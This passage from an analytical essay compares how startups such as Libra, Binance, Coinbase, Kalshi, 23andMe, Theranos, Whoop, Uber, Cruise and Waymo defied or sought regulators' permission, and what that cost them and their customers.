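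Regulators could block Libra without taking anything away from anyone, since none of Facebook's more than two billion users were using it. Facebook's size made regulators more cautious, because Libra could have become important to the world's payment system within months, whereas a startup's currency might take ten years to matter. Finance ministers and central bankers objected almost at once, and France said it would not allow Libra in Europe.

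Libra also depended on payment companies to move money in and out. In October 2019, Senators Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that joining Libra would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three withdrew within days. The senators had no power to order them to leave, but the warning was enough because the companies earned far more from their existing business than they could expect from Libra.

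The remaining partners redesigned the currency, renamed it Diem and planned to issue it through Silvergate, a small California bank. In January 2022 they gave up and sold the technology to Silvergate for about $200 million. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, said in 2024 that the Federal Reserve had been ready to allow a limited trial until the treasury secretary objected. He said the Fed's lawyers then told the banks involved that they were not comfortable with the plan. Marcus is not a neutral source, but banks tend to treat such a remark from a supervisor as an instruction.

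Regulators never fined Libra, but it never launched, and the law did not change in time to save it. Tether, a company that had issued a dollar stablecoin in 2014 without waiting for American approval, did much better. In 2021 it paid $18.5 million to settle with New York and $41 million to settle with a federal regulator, both over misleading statements about its reserves. By the end of 2025, more than $180 billion of its coins were in circulation. Facebook probably could not have copied Tether, which started as an obscure offshore company with no payment partners for senators to write to.

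### BlockFi, Binance and Coinbase

Crypto companies face both securities law and money transmission rules, which carry very different penalties. Securities law, which caused problems for Prosper, mostly brings civil penalties for a company that fails to register. Money transmission, which means taking money from one person to send to another, requires a licence in almost every state. Under a federal statute, anyone who knowingly owns or runs an unlicensed money transmitter faces up to five years in prison, even if they did not know that the state required a licence.

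A legal gray area is much less useful to a payment company than it was to Uber. Charlie Shrem, who ran an early bitcoin exchange called BitInstant, pleaded guilty to aiding an unlicensed money transmitter and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2014. His customers included a man who resold bitcoins to drug buyers.

Coinbase, founded in San Francisco in 2012, registered with the Treasury as a money transmitter and spent years collecting state licences. But it let customers trade many tokens without registering as a securities exchange, maintaining that the tokens were not securities. In June 2023 the SEC sued it for operating an unregistered exchange. Barry and Pollman expected the threat of prison to make payment startups cautious. It seems to have made Coinbase cautious, but only about the money-transmitter rule, which carried that threat.

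Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, served Americans from 2017 without registering with the Treasury or running an adequate programme against money laundering. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, more than two and a half times the $1.6 billion in profit that the Justice Department said it had made from American users. Zhao resigned, paid $50 million and served four months in prison. The exchange kept operating outside the United States and remained the largest in the world.

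BlockFi broke securities law by offering interest-bearing cryptocurrency accounts without registering the accounts or itself. From 2019 it took deposits of cryptocurrency, lent them to trading firms and paid customers interest of up to about 9 percent. By December 2021, more than 570,000 investors had $10.4 billion in the accounts. In February 2022 BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million, split between the SEC and the states, and to stop opening such accounts for Americans. It went bankrupt that November.

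The exchanges depended on banks too, because customers need a way to pay in dollars. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many American banks, asked several of them in writing to pause crypto activities, but it made no public rule that an exchange could challenge. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and its separate American exchange, Binance.US. Within days, before any judge had ruled, Binance.US told customers that its banks were preparing to cut it off, and it stopped taking dollar deposits.

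### A change of government

By 2024, the crypto industry had good reason to spend money on elections. Its main campaign group, Fairshake, whose largest donors included Coinbase, spent more than $130 million on that year's congressional races. About $40 million of this went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the senators who had written to Libra's partners. Brown lost his seat, and Donald Trump, who had promised to end the Biden administration's campaign against crypto, won the presidency.

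In February 2025 the SEC's new officials dropped its case against Coinbase without a penalty, although Congress had not changed the law and a judge had ruled the year before that most of the case could go ahead. Bank regulators withdrew their warnings about crypto that spring, and the Justice Department told prosecutors to be more selective about charging unlicensed money transmission. In October Trump pardoned Zhao. Waiting for a friendlier government worked much better for Coinbase than trying to win over the previous one, but it had to pay lawyers and keep banks willing to serve it for almost twenty-one months after the SEC sued, and a small startup would probably have run out of money in that time.

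Congress passed a statute for stablecoin issuers, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025 and which takes effect by January 18, 2027. It requires an issuer to hold a dollar of safe reserves for every dollar of coins, publish monthly reports on those reserves and get a licence from a federal or state regulator. Issuers may not pay interest to holders. The act also restricts companies outside finance. A large public technology company can issue a stablecoin only if a committee of senior officials unanimously agrees, which makes it difficult for Meta to offer a coin like Libra, the one it proposed, even though such coins are now legal.

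The exchanges have had less success. Their bill, the Clarity Act, would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a smaller agency that regulates futures and similar contracts. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill would give the CFTC most of the authority, which critics see as a way to avoid scrutiny. The House passed a version in 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The bill will expire on January 3, 2027 (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*), and the next Congress will have Democratic majorities.

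Coinbase has therefore passed the first test of success, survival, but not yet the second. It operates under enforcement discretion, which a future SEC could withdraw. The dismissal prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again, but not from suing over Coinbase's future conduct. States can also sue, and Oregon's attorney general did so over similar allegations two months after the SEC stopped. NPR quotes a Coinbase executive who, before the Senate vote, called the lack of clear oversight "an abomination". Coinbase had just benefited from that lack of oversight, but the complaint is reasonable if the company was worried about the next election.

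### Was it worth it?

The GENIUS Act, which passed the Senate with 68 votes, 18 of them from Democrats, supports the case for the industry's strategy. Barry and Pollman expected national law to be the hardest kind for a startup to change, but crypto companies changed federal law within nine months of an election. Fairshake's $130 million was also far less than Binance's $4.3 billion penalty. But Fairshake should not get all the credit, because the SEC changed course as a result of Trump's win, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race.

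Customers paid a much larger share of the cost. FTX, a crypto exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had been the industry's best-known lobbyist in Washington until the collapse, which somewhat weakens the idea that officials learn what they need to know from companies already in the market.

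FTX's bankruptcy managers say that most customers will get back about 119 percent of what they were owed, but the managers calculated the debts at November 2022 prices. A customer who had one bitcoin at FTX had a claim for $16,871 and could expect about $20,000. When payments began in February 2025, a bitcoin cost about $95,000, so the customer could buy back roughly a fifth of one. BlockFi, which had lent heavily to FTX's sister company, also went bankrupt in November 2022. It eventually repaid its interest-account customers in full, but also at 2022 prices.

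Japan's experience suggests that earlier rules for crypto would have protected some customers, even though fraud was already illegal. Japan had required exchanges to register since 2017, after thefts from a Tokyo exchange, and later made them keep customers' assets separate from their own. Customers of FTX's Japanese branch could withdraw their money in February 2023, two years before the main payments began elsewhere.

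BlockFi's website said that its loans to institutions were typically backed by collateral worth more than the loan. The SEC found that this was true of about 24 percent of them in 2019 and 16 percent in 2020. Registration is meant to make companies disclose such figures, and many depositors would surely have hesitated had they seen them. The industry's political spending did benefit the companies that survived, but customers of the ones that failed had unknowingly funded much of it.

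### Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if something happens and nothing if it does not. A contract trading at 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. States regulate gambling, but federal law treats event contracts as derivatives, meaning contracts whose value depends on something else. The CFTC regulates the exchanges that list them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The agency can forbid a contract that involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

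Polymarket opened in 2020 without registering. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million and made it block Americans, and it moved its business offshore. Some Americans kept using it by disguising their location. The FBI searched its founder's home a week after the 2024 election, but the new administration closed the investigation in July 2025. Polymarket then bought a small licensed exchange for $112 million, eighty times the fine, and began to return to the American market that December.

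Kalshi, by contrast, obtained a CFTC licence in 2020, before it opened. A licensed exchange can list a new contract by certifying that it is lawful, and the CFTC must object to stop it. So after Kalshi was approved as an exchange, its new products faced only after-the-fact enforcement. In 2023 the CFTC objected to Kalshi's election contracts. Kalshi sued and won the following year, when a judge held that elections were not gaming. The agency appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025, after the change of administration, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

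By then Kalshi had made the bolder move of listing contracts on sports, which look much like bets. It began in January 2025, within days of Trump's inauguration. A sportsbook needs a licence in each state and pays the state's gambling taxes, but Kalshi offered its contracts nationwide without getting these licences or paying these taxes. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) cites the agency's figures showing that about 1.55 million accounts traded roughly $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025, or nearly $4,000 per account. These amounts include repeated buying and selling, so customers had much less at risk.

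States ordered Kalshi to stop, and Kalshi argued that federal law preempted, or overrode, theirs. Ride-hailing companies had used preemption against cities, but courts disagree on whether it applies to Kalshi. In April 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey sided with Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026). In August, another appeals court held that the sports contracts were gambling and sided with Nevada (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026). In September, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to resolve the matter (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). The state's supporters include a tribe with gambling interests and the NFL (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026).

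The CFTC has mostly taken Kalshi's side. In February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban all event contracts in the forbidden categories, and in June the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a narrower test, with a definition of "gaming". In October the agency proposed rules asserting that states have no authority over these markets (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). On December 4 it approved the final version of the June proposal, under which a contract "involves" a forbidden activity only if that activity determines the payout, and even then it must consider the public interest before banning the contract. However, on December 3 it also proposed limits on advertising, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards.

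A final rule is harder to reverse than a dropped lawsuit, because a later commission would have to propose a new rule, take comments and give reasons. But a final rule can't settle the dispute with the states. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Supreme Court could decide that Congress never meant futures law to cover sports betting. Kalshi's business in much of the country would then depend on state gambling regulators, and it has been fighting most of them for two years.

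California sued Kalshi on December 2, 2026 (CBS News' *California sues Kalshi, alleging prediction market is running illegal sports betting operation* (2026)). The state's voters rejected two measures to legalise sports betting in 2022, with 33 and 18 percent in favour, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*. Kang defended early deployment as a way of finding out what the public wants, but Kalshi offered its product in California after the public had already been asked. Voters who have now tried it might answer differently, but Kalshi is asking judges for a ruling that would apply regardless of what voters want.

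### The British sandbox

Britain tried to give startups a quicker way to ask permission. In 2016 its Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for finance. An accepted firm receives limited authorisation and tests its product on a small number of real customers, usually for about six months, with safeguards such as a promise to compensate anyone who loses money. According to the authority's *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), 146 firms applied for the first two rounds. The authority accepted 50, and 41 of them ran tests. About 90 percent of the firms that finished testing in the first round moved towards a wider launch.

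That success rate is weak evidence by itself that the sandbox helped, because the authority picked the applicants it thought most promising. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares firms in the sandbox with similar firms outside it, and firms admitted in early rounds with those admitted later. The second comparison is more convincing, since the authority had judged both groups good enough to enter. After entering, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than the comparison firms, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive. The effect on funding was largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about.

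The study measured benefits to firms and investors, but a product can attract capital without benefiting its customers. The authority's own report is more encouraging about customers because it describes safeguards agreed before each test. However, the tests were too small to show how a product would work with a million users.

An American agency would find it hard to copy the scheme, because no single regulator could promise a startup that the others would not take action against it. Arizona opened a state sandbox in 2018, but it could not waive federal law or authorize firms to sell in other states, and only a handful of companies joined.

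## Consumer genetic tests, laboratory tests and wearables

Medical device makers in the United States answer mainly to one regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas a financial startup may answer to dozens. Most new devices that carry any real risk need the FDA's permission before they can be sold. The most common route is clearance, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market.

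The law defines a medical device largely as something intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a company can sometimes avoid FDA review by changing what it claims about its product. When the agency thinks a company has broken the law, it often begins with a warning letter, which describes the violation and usually asks for a reply within fifteen working days. The letter carries no penalty, but it puts pressure on the company because measures such as a court order or seizure of the goods may follow, and because investors, retailers and customers' lawyers may react.

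### 23andMe

The Californian company 23andMe began selling genetic tests to the public in November 2007. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and read online about their ancestry and their risk of various diseases. The FDA did little about such tests until May 2010, when a competitor, Pathway Genomics, announced that it would sell kits in about 6,000 Walgreens drugstores. The agency wrote to Pathway, and Walgreens dropped the plan within days. 23andMe sold its tests online, so no retailer could drop them. The company kept selling them after the FDA told it a month later that its test was a medical device.

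23andMe applied for FDA clearance in 2012, but by the following summer it had stopped communicating with the agency and was preparing a national television campaign. In November 2013, the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013) told the company to stop marketing a service that promised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions". More than five years after sales began, the agency complained, 23andMe had not even started some of the necessary studies (Comstock, *FDA tells 23andMe to stop, get clearance*). The FDA worried especially about reports on breast cancer genes and drug reactions, because a false alarm might lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a patient might change a dose without asking a doctor.

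Distributing an uncleared device is a federal crime, as Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013) pointed out. The threat of prison had made payment companies cautious, but it did not stop 23andMe from selling its genetic tests for six years, presumably because prosecution seemed unlikely.

The warning letter worked much better. Three days later, 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the FDA's expectations on timing and communication, and in early December it stopped giving health reports to new customers. It had nearly half a million customers by then, but they had little reason to defend it politically. Most people take a genetic test once, and those who already had their reports lost nothing when the company stopped selling them.

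23andMe could also comply without losing its whole business. Ancestry tests were not medical, so it kept selling them, along with raw genetic data that customers could take to other websites for interpretation. It kept its database too, and in January 2015 the drug company Genentech agreed to pay up to $60 million to use part of it for research on Parkinson's disease.

The health reports returned in stages. In February 2015 the FDA authorised a test that shows whether a healthy person carries the gene for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and decided to exempt similar carrier tests from review. In April 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's. For both authorisations, 23andMe had to show that the results were accurate and that ordinary people could understand the reports.

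So 23andMe survived and the FDA opened a new route, but the company came back with far fewer reports and had to prove that they worked. The evidence requirement probably also protected it from competitors that could not afford the studies. 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, after demand for a product that people buy only once had fallen sharply and hackers had stolen data on millions of customers.

### Laboratory-developed tests

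The FDA had far less success with laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying a kit. Congress gave the agency power over medical devices in 1976. The FDA later said this power covered laboratories' own tests, but it would generally not enforce the rules against them. At the time, most were simple tests that a hospital ran for its own patients. The policy did not cover 23andMe, because the FDA held that no single laboratory had both developed and run its test.

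Over the following decades, laboratories used the same freedom to sell complex genetic and cancer tests nationwide. The FDA proposed to regulate these tests in 2014 and shelved the plan after the 2016 election. A bill to settle the question failed in Congress in 2022. When the agency issued a rule in May 2024, it estimated that nearly 1,200 laboratories were offering about 80,000 such tests and that compliance would cost more than $1 billion a year.

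By then the laboratories had allies that 23andMe lacked. University hospitals ran many of the tests, and doctors relied on them for patients with rare diseases that had no commercial kit. A new company has to persuade cautious hospitals to use its product, but once a test is part of routine care, the hospitals will defend it. The FDA recognised this reliance and agreed not to require review of most tests already on the market. This weakened the rule considerably, because the existing tests were the ones whose quality had worried the agency.

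The laboratories sued anyway. In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, holding that a laboratory test is a professional service, not a device that is manufactured and sold. The government did not appeal, and in September the FDA formally restored the old wording of its regulation. The FDA had told laboratories for years that it would leave them alone, so they had not defied anyone. That long tolerance had hurt the agency by letting the industry grow and by making its claim of authority look new.

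It is hard to say whether patients gained. The FDA found problems with test design or validation in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories to authorise their own Covid-19 tests. But its authorisation requirement had also delayed testing in February 2020, when the government's own kit was faulty and hospitals badly needed an alternative.

### Theranos

Theranos used this freedom to start selling blood tests without first showing the FDA that its machine worked. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 to run tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and it built a machine called the Edison to do this. Theranos would have needed FDA clearance to sell the Edison to other laboratories, but it kept the machines in its own laboratory and sold only the results.

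From 2013 Theranos collected samples in Walgreens stores, eventually about 40, nearly all in Arizona. Walgreens had abandoned Pathway after one FDA letter, but the FDA sent no such letter about Theranos, and Walgreens never properly checked the technology. In 2015 Theranos also helped persuade Arizona to let people order blood tests without a doctor. A doctor might have been the first to notice an odd result.

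That October, the journalist John Carreyrou reported in The Wall Street Journal that Theranos was running only a small share of its tests on the Edison. The FDA had already inspected the company and objected to its blood-collection tube, which it could regulate as a device in its own right. After a complaint from a former employee, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies laboratories, found that failings in the company's California laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". It revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016. By then Theranos had voided two years of Edison results.

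Arizona's attorney general obtained $4.65 million in refunds for customers. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, the same year of defrauding both investors and patients. Holmes was sentenced to more than eleven years in prison.

Laboratories could fairly reply that the existing system closed Theranos without a new FDA rule, but this took almost three years from the first Walgreens tests and depended on a newspaper and a whistle-blower. Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that an inspector visited in 2013 and never saw the room where Theranos kept the Edisons.

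### Whoop's blood-pressure feature

Whoop, a Boston company, sells a fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning by shining light into the skin. The user first calibrates it with an ordinary cuff. Whoop called this a wellness feature, relying on a 2016 law that exempts software meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

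FDA officials met with the company twice that month but failed to persuade it. In July, FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) argued that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, regardless of a company's disclaimers. The agency also cited Whoop's claim to offer "medical-grade" insights, a color-coded gauge, and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. A falsely low reading might reassure such a user, and a doctor who then measured a high one might attribute it to nerves.

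Karow (2026), a medical-device consultant, objects in *WHOOP, There It Is* that this reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, because weight is used to diagnose obesity. The objection is good against the legal theory but weaker against the agency's concern about safety, because people can usually tell that they are overweight without a scale, while high blood pressure often has no symptoms.

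Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that Whoop had refused to disable its blood pressure feature. In September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told the public to avoid all such unauthorized features and repeated that they fell outside the agency's wellness policy, but the agency did not seek a court order.

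FDA reversed its position on January 6, 2026, when it revised its guidance on low-risk products. *General Wellness* (2026) allows a non-invasive wearable to show blood pressure if the feature is solely for wellness. The company may not name a disease, guide treatment or call the product medical or clinical grade, and it must have validated any numbers that resemble clinical readings. In June, FDA told Whoop in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified".

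Whoop gave up very little. Karow found in January that the company had dropped the "medical-grade" wording for the feature but seemed to have changed little else. Whoop made further modifications before the June letter and described them as "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. Investors valued the company at $10.1 billion in March, while the warning letter was still formally open.

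### Resistance or politics?

A change of leadership cannot explain the reversal. Marty Makary was FDA commissioner from March 2025 until he resigned in May 2026, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns, Kyle Diamantas Steps In as Acting Head* (2026), so he ran the agency both when it warned Whoop and when it changed the guidance. The June letter came after he left, but it applied the January policy. The same official signed both the letter and the original warning.

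Political support for wearables also predated the dispute. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted every American to wear one within four years. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) notes that he named Whoop among his examples less than a month before the warning. *The FDA-Whoop drama & new details about pharma-telehealth deals* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, had recently met Kennedy. Access to the secretary evidently did not stop the agency's device staff from acting.

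The most likely explanation is that the leaders imposed their existing preference on the staff. Newberger, Mullen and Gonzalez (2025) had described a gap between leaders and staff that October in *HHS Divided*, complaining that the device centre was sending warning letters about low-risk consumer products it would once have ignored. Makary announced the new policy himself at a consumer electronics show, and the FDA eased its guidance on software that advises doctors the same day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*. The guidance change had nothing to do with Whoop, which suggests a wider programme of deregulation.

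Whoop's resistance probably influenced the details of the guidance. Its examples of acceptable products include a wrist-worn band that tracks activity and recovery and uses light to estimate blood pressure, much like Whoop's own. Ahmed credits the company's persistence, and says in SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature* that many experts had advised removing the feature. But if Whoop had removed it in July, it could have restored it in January. Defiance seems to have gained the company about six months of use and perhaps a more favorable rule, though the rule would probably have loosened anyway.

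### When the FDA holds and when it yields

Owlet sold a sock that tracked a baby's heart rate and oxygen level. The FDA sent the company a warning letter in October 2021, and Owlet withdrew the sock from the American market within weeks. It obtained authorisation for a new version two years later. Owlet might have needed authorisation even under the 2026 policy, because FDA officials have since told companies that measuring an infant's blood oxygen may not count as wellness. Officials would also want to avoid having to explain an injury caused by a mistake about a baby's breathing.

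For products used by adults, the FDA has been more willing to base its regulation on what the company claims. Whoop may show a blood-pressure reading but may not offer to detect hypertension. Apple may warn users of possible hypertension because it got clearance for that feature in September 2025. Companies can easily comply with this distinction, but it does little about the danger the FDA described in 2025, since a person with hypertension can still read the number and feel reassured. The agency encourages companies to publish their validation studies but does not require it, and it has set no specific standard for them.

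The FDA based neither its 2013 letter to 23andMe nor its 2025 letter to Whoop on a known injury. It was predicting harm that would be hard to trace even if it happened, because nobody can easily connect a stroke with a reassuring reading on a phone several years earlier. Political leaders can therefore easily overrule its position. Companies also cannot count on the new policy lasting, because the guidance binds neither the FDA nor the courts, and a later commissioner could withdraw it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, such as wellness chatbots.

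## Driverless cars

A wearable maker can avoid FDA review by marketing a blood-pressure reading as a wellness feature. Carmakers have a similar option, because American law treats self-driving cars very differently from cars that assist a driver, even if both run much the same software.

Carmakers in the United States can sell a new model without a regulator first approving its safety. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The agency can test the cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. None of its standards covers how well software drives.

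States decide who may operate a car on their roads, so a company that wants to remove the driver mainly needs permission from states. California requires separate permits for testing with a human at the wheel, testing without one, and commercial service. The utilities commission that legalised ride-hailing must also approve paid rides. Arizona, by contrast, required almost nothing when testing began there.

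### The human at the wheel

On December 14, 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the required testing permit, which cost $150 and was held by 20 other companies. Uber argued that the cars were no more autonomous than a Tesla running Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches, because an employee sat at the wheel ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop the same day and revoked the registrations of its 16 cars a week later. Uber's taxi service had relied on thousands of drivers' own cars, but the self-driving project had only a few test cars, all registered with the DMV.

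Uber sent its self-driving cars to Arizona, whose governor had invited them. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking in self-driving mode and had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The board also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and Arizona's lack of oversight.

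Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company stopped testing everywhere for nine months. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Having a human nominally in charge protected the company from blame but failed to protect Herzberg, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and Uber had done little to allow for that.

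Tesla has succeeded with the argument that failed for Uber, that its software only assists a human driver. California's permit rules cover technology that can drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and they exclude systems that only assist a driver. Tesla tells regulators that the customer must constantly supervise Full Self-Driving, the more advanced package it has sold since 2016, although the software can now handle most of a city journey. The customer is legally the driver, so Tesla needs no state permit in advance and instead faces enforcement after the fact, mostly by NHTSA. Oddly, Uber needed a permit even though paid employees, rather than customers, supervised its software.

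This route has had consequences for Tesla, but they have been small for a company of its size. In December 2023 it recalled more than 2 million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall was a software update sent over the internet. Four months later, NHTSA linked drivers' misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

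The California DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge agreed in December 2025 and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it accepted the changes and dropped the suspension. By then, Tesla had sold the software under the disputed names for more than nine years.

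Lawsuits over injuries and deaths have been more expensive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. Calling the customer the driver therefore reduces Tesla's liability but doesn't eliminate it. But the award was less than one day of the company's revenue, so only a long series of such verdicts would make the strategy a bad one.

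### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had the permits that Uber lacked. In August 2023 California let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars obstructed fire crews.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators but did not mention the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that the staff had relied on the video to show what happened, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The DMV said it had never seen the footage of the dragging. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the danger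 and the misrepresentation.

Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. By comparison, General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

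The omission contributed to Cruise's downfall, but the company was also losing money quickly, and General Motors blamed growing competition as well. A human driver was at fault in the first collision, and Cruise could probably have explained the second as a software error and fixed it. Concealment made this much harder. A regulator cannot watch every car, so it relies on the company's account of what went wrong. Once the DMV doubted Cruise's account, it had little basis for letting the cars back on the road.

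### Waymo's slower route

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Alphabet, asked for each permission in turn. It received California's first permit for driverless tests in 2018, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 and began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. While seeking California's approval, it used Arizona's looser rules to open a driverless service near Phoenix in 2020, almost three years before California allowed it to charge for one. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that starts on closed courses and moves to public roads in phases.

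Few startups could afford to seek permission patiently. PerceptIn, a small self-driving company, sought it in China, Europe, Japan and the United States. Wu and Liu report in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* that the company spent 42 percent of its annual budget on regulation, compared with an average of 13 percent for software companies. It took at least eight months to get to market after its technology was ready. Its test data from California did not count when it applied in Indiana. Wu and Liu worked for PerceptIn and had reason to complain, but their account helps explain why the company that asked for permission most patiently was one funded by Alphabet.

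By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. That month the company reported that its cars had been involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the areas where it operates, and raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. The obvious objection is that Waymo's employees chose these methods.

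The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and kept only the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about, because robotaxi companies also report small bumps that human drivers ignore. They compared these crashes with police-reported crashes in the same areas and years, and found that Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower.

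Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is roughly 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference much too large to be chance. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin it was slightly higher, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) attributed to the small number of miles driven there, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026).

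The study's analysis is independent, but some of its data came from Waymo, which wrote the crash descriptions and supplied its own mileage. 快科技 reports other limits. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt, and the data came from 2021 to 2024, before the public freeway service began. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association also wants claims data on the frequency, severity and cost of crashes before it treats automated miles differently.

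We can reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on city streets. We can be less certain that they cause fewer deaths, because road deaths are rare. The US has about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles of average driving would produce only about three.

### The freeway bar

Despite Waymo's low crash rates, the California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*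 (2026) reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve its handling of construction zones, and that the DMV blamed the company for entering one again despite earlier restrictions and fixes.

Nobody was hurt. Crash statistics are a poor measure of this kind of error, because they leave out cases where a car enters a work zone and hits nothing, even if it nearly kills a road worker.

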